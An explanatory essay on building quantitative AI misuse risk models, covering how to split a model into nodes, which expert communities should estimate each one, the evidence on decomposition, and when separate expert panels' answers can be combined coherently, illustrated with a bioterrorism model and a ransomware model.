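# Matching experts to the parts of an AI risk model

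## Why no single expert can fill in an AI risk model

A quantitative AI risk model calculates how much harm to expect from some use or misuse of artificial intelligence. The modelling team first chooses a path to harm and breaks it into steps. It then gives each step a number, which may be a probability, a count of attempts per year, a sum of money or a number of deaths. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls the first stage scenario building and the second risk estimation, and argues that a decision-maker needs both. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which American nuclear regulators split a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events and estimated the probability of each.

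### The parts of a risk model

Each quantity in such a model is a node. In the simplest models the nodes form a chain, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies three factors along it: how often someone starts the sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to be completed, and how much harm follows if it is. Suppose criminals try to break into a company's network 20 times a year and succeed half the time. One in five of the intruders who get in reaches the payment system, and each of those steals $3 million. The expected loss is 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $3 million, or $6 million a year.

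The "one in five" is a conditional probability. It applies only to intruders who have already got in, and they are probably more skilled than the average person who tries to get in. An expert who answers for everyone who tries will give a number that is too low.

The baseline is the set of values that hold when attackers have no useful help from AI. Uplift is the change in a node's value once an AI system of some stated capability is available. Suppose AI help lets the same criminals get in three times out of four. The expected loss then rises by $3 million to $9 million, entirely because of uplift on one node.

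Some teams use a network instead of a chain. A Bayesian network is a diagram of quantities that influence one another, in which each quantity, or node, has a separate probability for each combination of its influences. This lets the team account for an AI skill that may help at several steps, but it also requires many more questions. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no influences needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Teams can shorten the list by treating the nodes as independent of each other, which Jackson and colleagues say most current models do, rarely with good reason.

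Since nobody knows these values exactly, experts usually give a range for each node as well as a best guess. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results measures how uncertain the final answer is.

### Why the numbers come from people

Modelling teams would rather measure these values than ask experts for them, but Murray and colleagues found few data on harm that anyone could tie directly to AI systems. Incident records also often lack the detail a model needs. For example, Jackson and colleagues report that public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically leave out any part that AI played, even where other sources confirm it. They also expect the baseline to get harder to observe, because attackers who work without AI will become hard to find.

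There is almost no record of the worst harms. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic on purpose, which limits how likely such an attack can be, but only loosely. Fifty years without an attack would be 93% likely if the chance were 0.15% a year, and still 60% likely if it were 1% a year. The record therefore does little to distinguish these two estimates, even though one is nearly seven times the other.

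Tests of AI systems fill only part of the gap. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing systems, measures capability. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, never as its result. A high score on laboratory questions is some evidence of what an attacker could learn from the system, but not of how many people want to attack or whether the police would find them first.

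The remaining option is elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities, with their uncertainty, from people. A panel is a group of experts who estimate a given set of nodes. Elicitation is slow and expensive, and the experts' biases can distort the results. The shortage of data is still a problem, because experts struggle to give an informed judgement without evidence. Even so, developers may have little choice, because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk modelling by "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define them.

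### A model small enough to work by hand

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how likely a lone attacker is to cause an epidemic, and how far AI might raise that chance. Righetti is a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit that works on AI policy. He defines a lone attacker as one person, or a group of up to five, acting on nobody's orders, and an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

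He divides the world's potential attackers into three groups by education: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. He counts only those who could afford the equipment. The table below lists six parameters, some with a different value for each group. Where a cell has an arrow, the first value is the baseline and the second applies with AI help.

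| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Education and income statistics |
| L: share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Virology |
| O: share of those who would also get past practical obstacles and the police | 67% | 33% | 33% | Policing, control of biological supplies |
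| R: number per million who try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Terrorism studies |
| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Virology, epidemiology |
| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Epidemiology |

The baseline takes a few lines of multiplication. The first four parameters give the number of successful releases to expect each year from each group:

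- Biology PhDs: 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3 per million = 0.0060
- Science graduates: 20 million × 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.03 per million = 0.0020
- Everyone else: 200 million × 0.001 × 0.33 × 0.01 per million = 0.0007

The sum is 0.0087 releases a year, or roughly one every 115 years. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.17%. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations over the full ranges and got a median of 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. About 70% of the point estimate comes from the PhDs, who are by far the smallest group.

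Multiplying 0.17% by 2.5 million gives about 4,300 expected deaths a year, but the simulated median is 2,000. Much of the gap comes from the shape of the range for D, which runs from 100,000 to 10 million. On the skewed (lognormal) curve that Righetti uses, half the epidemics kill fewer than a million people, but a few very large ones raise the average to about 2.5 million. An expert asked for a best guess could reasonably give either the median or the average.

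In his summary table, Righetti mistakenly labels O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", the reverse of the wording above. In his chapter on the parameter, he defines O as the share who overcome the obstacles, gives PhDs the higher value because they have more plausible reasons for what they are doing, and multiplies by O to find how many people could carry out an attack.

The slip is easy to miss because it changes the result with AI but not the baseline. If the 67% and 33% were the shares who fail, the PhDs' contribution to the baseline would halve and that of the other two groups would double, but the total would still be 0.17%.

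For the AI case, Righetti supposes that a future system passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work for an influenza virus by ten percentage points, and it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security judges rates as satisfactory. He also supposes that nobody has added further safeguards. With the values after the arrows, and O as the share who get through, the annual chance of an epidemic is about 1.4%. The mistaken reading would give 2.4%. His simulated median is 1.05%, seven times the baseline, with a 90% range from 0.15% to almost 13%.

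Part of the remaining gap seems to come from the summary table, whose values differ from those in the chapters. The table in the chapter on O gives 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other two groups, although the chapter's text puts novices at 50%. The chapter on L gives a baseline of 0.05%, not 0.1%, for people without a science degree. With the chapters' tabulated values, the point estimates become 0.15% and 1.1%, very close to both simulated medians.

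Using the summary values, raising only the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% increases the annual chance from 0.17% to 0.57%. This success rate is the only quantity that the imagined trial would measure. Righetti then doubles the PhDs' success and multiplies everyone else's by ten, on the view that a system able to teach graduates would help other people too. These changes bring the annual chance to 0.81%. Finally, Righetti doubles R for everyone without a PhD, because people who expect to succeed may be more willing to try, and this brings it to 1.4%.

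He leaves O unchanged. He expects AI to help attackers plan, but he also expects the people who get through the laboratory stage with AI's help to be less able, on average, than those who got through unaided, and he assumes that the two effects roughly cancel. So less than a third of the increase would come from measurement, and the rest would come from judgement. Some of that judgement is about how would-be terrorists respond to better odds, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

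### Six parameters, at least four professions

The number of potential attackers is the easiest parameter to research, and a careful statistician could estimate it without knowing any virology. For biology PhDs, Righetti starts from official American data (about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year) and multiplies by 16 to include past years' graduates, by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gives about 87,000, which he treats as 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after checking it against private sources.

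Laboratory success is a question for virologists, and they disagree about it. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a PhD would struggle with a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. L also depends on how long attackers keep trying. In a survey Righetti draws on, the median answers put a science graduate's chance of success at 0.8% after three months of trying, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Virologists have no special insight into how many attackers would keep trying for a year, so Righetti turned to case studies of bomb plots and biological crimes, then checked the answer against research on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. He settled on a rule that about half give up with each doubling of the time required.

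Whether someone gets past the practical obstacles depends on how well suppliers screen customers and how often the police notice an illegal laboratory. Estimating R is a job for people who study why anyone turns to mass violence. Righetti estimates it by comparing known attempts to obtain biological weapons with plots against American presidents, mass shootings and airline pilots who crash on purpose. His 90% range for R among PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of a hundred, whereas his range for the number of PhDs spans a factor of ten. He thinks government agencies with private information may be better placed to narrow the range for R.

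Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying three guesses: a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it, and an 80% chance that the outbreak then takes off. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. The first guess is a question for virologists, but the second depends on what attackers know and the third on how well public health services respond. For the number of deaths, he can use records of epidemics since 1600, and the disagreement is about rare, extreme epidemics. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

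Estimating the six parameters therefore takes expertise from at least four professions: virology, policing, terrorism research and epidemiology. The AI case also needs people who test AI systems. An excellent estimate of one parameter cannot make up for a poor guess at another, because the parameters are multiplied together. If virologists get L almost exactly right but somebody sets R ten times too high for every group, the final risk is still about ten times too high. Righetti chose all six values himself, after extensive reading and many interviews. The six specialists and five superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) who reviewed the model also each had to estimate all six.

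## Dividing the model so that each node has people who can estimate it

A modelling team can avoid asking virologists about terrorists by deciding who will estimate each node before it asks anyone for a number. For each node, the team writes down what a person would need to know to estimate it, then lists the communities whose members have this knowledge from their own work. These may be researchers in a discipline, officials, police officers or employees of a particular industry. If one community can cover the whole node, it becomes the node's owner, and the team recruits a panel from it. If none can, the team splits the node into parts with different owners, merges it with a neighbouring node, or rewords the question until one community can answer it.

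The table below applies this procedure to Righetti's six parameters for a lone attacker who tries to cause an epidemic. Righetti divided E into three guesses, and the other changes come from the procedure.

| Parameter | Knowledge it demands | Who has that knowledge | What to do with the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | Education and income statistics | Statisticians, labour economists | Keep whole |
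| L: share who could make a known virus | Difficulty of the laboratory work; how long attackers keep trying | Virologists; researchers who study plots | Split in two |
| O: share who get past practical obstacles and the police | How suppliers check customers; how the police find illegal laboratories | Suppliers and their regulators; counter-terrorism police | Split in two |
| R: number per million who try in a year | Why people attempt mass violence, and how often | Terrorism researchers, intelligence agencies | Keep whole, reword for the AI case |
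| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Whether a known virus could cause one; whether the attacker identifies it; whether the outbreak takes off | Virologists; no obvious owner; epidemiologists | Split in three |
| D: deaths if it does | Death tolls of past epidemics | Epidemiologists, historians of disease | Keep whole |

L needs to be split because the answer depends heavily on how long the attacker keeps trying. Going by the survey that Righetti used, an expert who assumes a year without saying so will put a science graduate's chance of success almost nine times as high as one who assumes three months, even if they agree about virology. After the split, virologists estimate the chance of success for several fixed periods, and people who have studied real plots estimate how many attackers would keep trying for each period.

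O splits similarly, into a part for people who know how suppliers check their customers and a part for people who know how the police work. These parts overlap where a supplier reports a suspicious order to the police, so the team must assign that safeguard to only one part.

R needs different wording for the AI case, where it depends on how would-be attackers respond to better odds. Terrorism researchers can't judge how much an AI system would improve a beginner's odds, so the team can give them a figure to assume. For example, it can ask how many more people would try if the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work rose from 1% to 11%.

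The procedure doesn't clearly assign anyone to estimate E, the chance that the attacker identifies a suitable virus. That chance depends on biology, on attackers and, in the AI case, on what they can learn from the system. E is therefore a joint node, and estimating it requires people who understand both AI and the domain. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper considered such people even rarer than domain experts.

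Epidemiologists can estimate both the last part of E and all of D, and it is simpler to keep these as two nodes and give both to the same panel. The team could instead merge them into one question: how many people would die after the release of a virus that can cause an epidemic? The share of the distribution above 10,000 deaths would then give the chance of an epidemic. But some outbreaks would die out quickly while others would kill millions, and one best guess with one range describes that badly. The six parameters have now become ten nodes.

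### How finely to cut

Splitting a node usually makes the questions easier to answer. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert answering a broad question has to weigh several factors at once, which makes the answer less accurate. Narrow nodes also match AI benchmarks better, since a benchmark usually tests a narrow skill. And a detailed model shows which step holds attackers back, so it helps a developer or a government decide where a safeguard would do the most good.

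A detailed model can leave out routes that an overall judgement would cover. An expert who estimates how often a hostile state gets into a company's network can draw on experience of such attacks by any route. A team that lists the routes separately counts only those it has thought of. Suppose the expert estimates 30%, and the team lists two routes with chances of 10% and 15%. If the attacker can try both and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5%. The other 6.5 percentage points come from routes the team didn't list. Modellers can add a "leak" term, an extra probability for causes outside the model, which would have to be about 8.5% here. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important, but they set it to zero to keep their first models simple.

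Narrow questions also let experts imagine different attacks. Suppose two experts estimate the chance that criminals get into a network, and then the chance that they reach the payment system once inside. The first expert imagines a stolen password, which makes it easy to get in (80%) but gives little access (10%). The second imagines a rare software flaw, which is hard to find (10%) but gives wide access (80%). Both believe 8% of attacks succeed. If the team averages their answers node by node, it gets 45% for each step and 20% for the whole attack, more than twice what either expert believes. If the team asks the first expert only about getting in and the second only about the payment system, the result is 64%.

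Murray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by taking all the values in each simulation run from the same expert. That works only if every expert estimates every node, and they don't when a team divides the model among panels. A divided model therefore needs a written description of the attack that is detailed enough for all the panels to imagine the same one.

A more detailed model also takes experts longer to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies has ten factors, each with a value at five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 estimates. Each estimate consists of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, so an expert would have to supply 200 numbers, with reasons,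 and then go through a second round. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

To shorten the list, the team did not ask about uplift on any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time. Even perfect AI help could raise such a step's success rate by at most about 18% in relative terms (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18).

### Rules for splitting

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues divide the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year, because AI could both attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster. They divide the chance of success most finely, working backwards from the harm to the events that it requires. They follow five rules:

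- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step, and until the steps capture every way in which AI could make a difference.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path.
- Leave out steps that would help the attacker but are not necessary.
- Leave out steps that fail for the same reasons as an earlier step, because the model would count one obstacle twice.
- Keep a step whole if choosing its parts would introduce more error than an overall estimate. This usually applies where there are data on how often the step succeeds but not on how attackers do it.

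Righetti's O is too coarse under the first rule, because it combines the two opposite effects of AI that he assumes cancel out. Splitting it into separate nodes would require an estimate of each effect. The last rule is a reason to keep D as a single node, because past death tolls are on record, while a model that calculates deaths using transmission rates, medical care and public behaviour would need many values, most of which are not on record.

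AI help with an optional step can still improve an attacker's chances. Under the third rule, the model will leave out this effect unless the experts account for it when they estimate the remaining steps.

For cyberattacks, modelling teams can take the steps in their model from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It lists 14 tactics, which are objectives such as getting into a network or moving around inside it, and the techniques attackers use for each. The cyber study by Murray and colleagues starts from these tactics. The team considered building a detailed tree of attacks on one typical network, but decided against it because one network could not represent a whole class of targets, data at that level were sparse, and experts might have faced more questions than they could answer.

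The team included a tactic in their model only if failing at it would clearly ruin the attack. For example, they sometimes gave reconnaissance a success rate of 100%, because an attacker who can't complete it never launches the attack, so the failure lowers the number of attempts instead. Attackers may use the same tactic several times in one attack. The team asked for one probability to cover all the uses, accepting some loss of accuracy to keep the question simple.

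The team splits a tactic into techniques if the relevant AI skills differ measurably between them, and it includes only techniques that are essential to the scenario. It keeps the tactic whole if the step almost always succeeds, since more detail would barely change the result, or if nobody knows how the attacker would proceed. For example, states get into networks by varied and often unknown methods, so a list of their techniques would be largely speculation.

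When the modelling team splits a tactic into techniques, it must also decide how they combine, because a panel that sees only one technique can't. Suppose two techniques work 50% and 40% of the time, independently of each other. If the attacker needs both, the tactic succeeds 20% of the time. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it succeeds 70% of the time (50% + 40% − 20%). If either is enough but the attacker can try only one, it succeeds between 40% and 50% of the time, depending on how often attackers choose each.

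Jackson and colleagues know of no catalogue like this for biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation, or loss of control over AI systems. Two teams that model the same biological attack may therefore divide it differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Detail and poor data

Participants in the 22-expert workshop doubted that current data justify very detailed models. When evidence is sparse, a detailed model's results can look more precise than they are, and may change sharply when poorly supported assumptions change.

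The number of possible pairwise correlations also grows faster than the number of parameters. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so dividing Righetti's six parameters into ten nodes raises the count from 15 to 45.

Some of these correlations are probably strong. For example, Jackson and colleagues say that an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at evading detection too. The team could model such links explicitly, but this takes extra parameters, and their uncertainty may outweigh the benefit.

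Conditional probabilities solve part of this problem, because the team can multiply them even though the steps depend on one another. The experts' errors are harder to deal with. If every panel underestimates what AI systems can do, every uplift estimate will be too low, and the errors will compound.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) ask when an AI system raises cyber risk past a level that society should tolerate. They would break each element of such a threshold into variables until the variables describe it fully, which could produce a very large network. Even so, they expect near-term research to concentrate on small and medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions. They also propose checking whether a network lacks any key variable and whether its structure agrees with established accounts of how attacks unfold. Modelers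 who share the workshop's doubts about detail could make a model too simple, and the first check guards against that.

### Evidence on decomposition

Decision researchers call splitting a question into parts "decomposition". *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) sets out three conditions under which it should help: the original quantity is hard to estimate, people's errors on the parts are smaller, in relative terms, than their error on the whole, and the errors on the parts do not tend strongly in the same direction. If two factors are each 20% too high, for example, their product is 44% too high.

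These conditions get harder to meet as the number of parts grows. On a logarithmic scale, the typical error of a product of n equally uncertain factors is √n times the error of one factor if the errors are independent, and n times if they are identical. The table shows how accurate each factor must be for decomposition to match an overall guess that is typically wrong by a factor of ten.

| Number of factors | Typical error allowed on each, if errors are independent | If all errors are identical |
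|---|---|---|
| 5 | Factor of 2.8 | Factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of 1.3 |

MacGregor and Armstrong tested decomposition on 280 people who had answered advertisements in a university newspaper. Some participants, chosen at random, estimated quantities directly, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. The others estimated components of each quantity, which the researchers multiplied together. Decomposition gave smaller errors for five of six quantities above 3.5 million. For car accidents, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of less than two.

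Across all six, the median improvement was about fourfold, measured as the ratio of the two error factors. The researchers describe the gain as roughly 20-fold, but that figure is the median difference between the factors. Only three of the five gains were statistically significant.

Decomposition made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. The typical error grew most for annual immigration from Argentina (2,800 people), from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. Participants disagreed as much about each component as about the total, so decomposition only gave them more chances to be wrong. MacGregor and Armstrong found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment. Decomposition cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to 3 for six large and uncertain quantities, but raised it from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 for five more familiar ones.

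These results support the first few divisions of a risk model more than the last few. Few people have a feel for an annual chance of 0.15%, so it makes sense to break it up. But a 20% chance that one step succeeds is an ordinary number, and these experiments give little reason to divide it further. This inference isn't certain, because MacGregor and Armstrong expected division to work the same way for very small numbers as for very large ones but tested only large ones.

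Some nodes remain extreme after every sensible split, and changing the unit may make these easier to estimate. Righetti's baseline for R among biology PhDs is 0.3 attempts per million people a year. A terrorism researcher may find it easier to estimate how many years would pass between attempts in a group of 150,000 PhDs who are all able to carry out an attack. Righetti's rate is equivalent to about 22 years between attempts in that group.

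Another way to decompose a probability is to condition it on a related event. Suppose suppliers report 30% of plots, and the police discover 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The overall chance of discovery is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10%, or 31%. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives a formula for the random error of decomposed probabilities, which is the inconsistency in a person's judgements rather than a bias in one direction. The formula uses the characteristics of the parts, and an analyst can compare the result with the random error of a direct estimate.

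Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher's *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) later tested this in two experiments, in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. The students' conditioned estimates were more accurate than their direct ones, and more consistent when they repeated the questionnaire.

The two findings are compatible, since errors in the estimates distort a weighted average less than a product. If both conditional estimates are 20% too high and the weights are right, the weighted average is 20% too high, but the product of two such estimates is 44% too high. Neither experiment tested specialists on their own subject, though. Someone who has seen hundreds of attacks may already have good overall judgement, and so gain less from splitting the estimate. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend first finding out how uncertain the overall estimate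 is, and decomposing it only if it is very uncertain. A team can check this with little effort by asking several experts to estimate the whole node and seeing how much their answers differ.

### Signs that a node is too coarse or too fine

A node is probably too coarse if experts answer "it depends" and then name something outside their own field, as when a virologist asks how long the attacker would keep trying. Another sign is that AI would raise the node's value for one reason and lower it for another. Wide disagreement among experts is a weaker sign, and the team should compare it only between nodes of the same kind. The experts in the ransomware study disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may be only because a probability can't exceed 100%.

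If experts are as unsure about the parts as they were about the whole, the team has probably divided the model too finely. It should also be suspicious if experts give the same reason for their answers to two different nodes, or have different attacks in mind when they explain their answers for a single node. The clearest warning is a conflict with real data, such as when the parts imply that 23.5% of attacks succeed but incident records show 30%. The team should then look first for routes missing from the model, and it may do better to restore the original node.

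Some odd answers have more than one possible explanation. One expert in the ransomware study gave the same value for a factor at all five levels of AI capability. The expert may have thought that AI would make no difference, or may have been unable to connect the benchmark tasks with the factor. The team has to ask which it was, because only the second explanation calls for a different question or a different expert.

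A team can also test whether a reviewer knows enough to own a set of nodes. In their methodology work, Murray and colleagues replaced three of the twelve baseline probabilities in a cyber model with false values, wrote false reasons to support them, and sent all twelve to an expert reviewer. He disputed all three false values. The test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of incidents to learn from, but it takes little effort to repeat elsewhere. If a reviewer accepts a false value that is badly wrong, the team should find another owner for that node or divide it differently.

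## One panel for the whole model or a panel for each part

Once a modelling team knows which communities can estimate each node, it has to choose between recruiting a single panel to estimate every node and giving each field its own panel, then combining the answers. A single panel makes it easier to keep the answers consistent, while separate panels let experts answer only for subjects they know.

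### The case for a single panel

Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, keep the same experts for a whole model. They argue that many estimates benefit when the expert has already made the others. For example, an expert who has just estimated how often criminals get into a network has had to think about who the criminals are and what access they gain, which helps in estimating what they do next.

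A constant panel also allows their sampling rule, in which each simulation run takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose two experts disagree about how much AI helps attackers. One expects 100 attempts a year with a 10% success rate, or 10 successful attacks. The other expects 10 attempts with a 1% success rate, or 0.1 successful attacks. If each run uses the same expert for both nodes, the average is 5.05 successful attacks a year. If each run picks an expert separately for each node, half the runs combine one expert's attempts with the other's success rate, and the average falls to about 3.0.

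The design depends on finding people who understand both AI and the domain of harm. Murray and colleagues say a single model can take them up to a month of part-time work. They expect such experts to be scarcer in biology than in cybersecurity, because biology has less in common with AI.

With a single panel for Righetti's bioterrorism model, virologists would also have to estimate how many people attempt mass murder. Experts who answer outside their field may fall back on a general impression of how dangerous AI is. Their answers would then be consistent with one another but could all be wrong in the same direction.

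### The case for separate panels

Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015) argue in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* that no single group could realistically "own" every probability in a very large model. Each field also keeps revising its data and theories, so a single model soon goes out of date. A specialist panel can update its own part without revisiting the rest, and it can explain its numbers if an auditor or regulator challenges them.

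With separate panels, each expert also has fewer estimates to make. The ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert. If three panels split the nodes equally, each expert would make about 17, but the team would have to recruit three groups.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used separate panels for different parts of the model in NUREG-1150, a study of severe reactor accidents that updated the Reactor Safety Study. One panel considered six questions about events inside the reactor vessel, including how much hydrogen an accident would produce and whether the bottom of the vessel would fail. Another considered eight questions about the release of radioactive material, such as how much the fuel would release inside the vessel and how much would later escape from the containment building. Other panels considered the loads that an accident would put on the containment building and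 how the structure would respond. For some questions about how often the core would be damaged, the project's own staff served as the panel.

Critics of earlier work had asked for experts with differing opinions, training in how to state probabilities, full documentation, and results that preserved the experts' uncertainty. The procedure for NUREG-1150 followed these principles. Panel members prepared their own analyses and discussed them before giving their probabilities. Because the results would influence its policy on severe accidents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a special committee of American and foreign specialists review the study's methods and conclusions, starting in June 1989.

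These principles improve each panel's work, but they don't settle whether the panels' answers can be combined. In a reactor accident, hotter fuel tends to produce more hydrogen and release more radioactive material. One panel estimated the hydrogen and another the release. If the analysts had drawn the two values independently, they would have understated the chance that both are high in the same accident.

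### When separate answers form one model

Smith and colleagues worked out when a team can combine the panels' answers. They imagine a single reasoner, the "supraBayesian", who adopts each panel's beliefs about its own field. The combined model is coherent if one person could hold all these beliefs at once and revise them according to the rules of probability. *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (Leonelli, Barons and Smith, 2018) gives a shorter version of the theory.

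In the theory's notation, panel i is responsible for some quantities Yᵢ, such as whether an attack succeeds. It also has parameters θᵢ, the unknown rates behind these quantities, such as the share of attacks that succeed. "A ⊥ B given C" means someone who knows C would learn nothing more about A from B. The theory has four main conditions.

**Agreement on structure.** All the panels must accept the same list of quantities and the same account of which ones depend on which. In a Bayesian network, this means agreeing that the joint probability of all the quantities is a product with one factor for each panel:

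f(y given θ) = f₁(y₁ given its influences, θ₁) × … × fₘ(yₘ given its influences, θₘ)

Smith and colleagues also want the panels to agree on which policies to compare and how to score their results.

Both papers use contaminated food to show what can go wrong with separate panels. In a slightly adapted version of the example, 50 of 100 batches are contaminated. Quality control lets 50 batches through, but only 5 of these are contaminated. If one panel sees only how many batches are contaminated and the other sees only how many get through, each estimates 50%. Multiplying the two estimates gives a 25% chance that a batch is contaminated and gets through, when the true share is 5%.

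The papers attribute this to evidence that informs both panels, and claim that a reasoner who saw the whole table would get about 5%. But in their model, contamination has no effect on whether a batch gets through, and under that assumption the whole table also gives about 25%. The mistake is in the agreed structure. The second panel should have estimated the share of contaminated batches that get through, which is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Multiplying this by the first panel's 50% gives the correct 5%.

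**Independence before the data.** Given the evidence that everyone shares, no panel's parameters may carry information about another's. If I₀ is the shared evidence, the condition is:

θ₁ ⊥ θ₂ ⊥ … ⊥ θₘ given I₀

If each panel's parameters are independent of the other panels' parameters, the probability distribution for all the parameters is the product of the panels' own distributions. A team can check for independence by asking each panel whether it would change its answer if it learned the true value of another panel's parameters. If it would, the parameters are not independent.

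The value of one panel's parameter must not limit the values that another panel's parameter can take. For instance, if one panel estimates the number of attempts and another the number of successes, the second number can't exceed the first. The team can avoid this by asking the second panel for the share of attempts that succeed, which can be anywhere from 0 to 100% regardless of the number of attempts.

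**Evidence that separates by panel.** Each panel must be able to learn from its own evidence without changing what the others should believe. Let Iᵢ be the evidence that panel i uses for its own parameters, I\* all the panels' Iᵢ taken together, and I₊ all the evidence that the team admits. The parameters of all panels except i are θ₋ᵢ. The theory has three requirements:

| Requirement | Formal statement | In words |
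|---|---|---|
| Delegable | I₊ ⊥ θ given I₀ and I\* | Nothing relevant is left over once the team has counted the shared evidence and what each panel uses for its own field |
| Separately informed | Iᵢ ⊥ θ₋ᵢ given I₀ and θᵢ | Panel i's evidence bears only on panel i's parameters |
| Cutting | I\* ⊥ θᵢ given I₀, Iᵢ and θ₋ᵢ | No other panel has used evidence that panel i would also want to use |

When the evidence consists of data x, there is a simpler test. The likelihood, which measures how well each set of parameter values explains the data, must split into one factor for each panel:

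l(θ given x) = l₁(θ₁ given t₁(x)) × … × lₘ(θₘ given tₘ(x))

Here tᵢ(x) is the part of the data that panel i uses. Leonelli and colleagues prove that a joined model that starts out coherent stays coherent when each panel updates alone if and only if new data pass this test (apart from a technical condition on the initial distributions).

Incident records often fail this test. Suppose one panel expects 100 attempts a year, another expects 10% of them to succeed, and the records include 5 successful attacks but leave out failed ones. The first panel could explain the records by halving its number of attempts, and the second by halving its success rate. If both do so, the joined model predicts 50 × 5%, or 2.5 successful attacks, half the recorded number. A team with only this kind of record can withhold it from both panels and use it to check the joined result.

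Randomised experiments are easier to assign to a single panel. Suppose a trial gives some participants an AI system and measures whether they complete one step. Its results are relevant only to the panel responsible for that step, provided the effect is the same outside the trial. Smith and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on which evidence to use, much as medical reviewers set rules for which trials to include. This may mean leaving out a study that one panel finds convincing but can't yet defend to others.

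The panels must together deliver enough for the team to calculate its final result. Formally, for every policy d and every agreed way U of scoring outcomes, the expected score must depend only on the panels' summaries Π₁, …, Πₘ. Smith and colleagues call a system of panels adequate if it meets this condition.

An average is enough when the model simply multiplies independent parameters, because the average of the product is then the product of the averages. It is not enough when the same uncertain parameter enters the calculation more than once. Suppose an attacker tries twice, and a panel thinks the success rate is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average is 50%, which suggests a 25% chance that both attempts succeed. The true chance is the average of 1% and 81%, or 41%. The difference is the variance of the success rate, 0.16, so the panel has to hand over the variance as well:

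E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Risk models often require the chance of at least one success in a year. In this example, that chance is 59% for two attempts, but using only the average would give 75%. With n attempts, the formula contains powers of θ up to θⁿ, and the team needs the average of each power (the moments of θ). Asking the panel for its whole distribution is usually simpler.

Smith and colleagues learned this from RODOS, a European system for managing nuclear emergencies that one of them helped develop after the Chernobyl accident. Its parts covered subjects such as how radioactive material is released and how it spreads through the air. Each part passed only a list of averages to the next, which in effect discarded the uncertainty.

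### The UK food security system

Smith and colleagues applied the theory with Warwickshire County Council in England, which wanted to know how cuts in central government funding would affect households that struggle to afford food. The council had to choose which services to provide and how. It cared about children's education, health, social unrest and cost.

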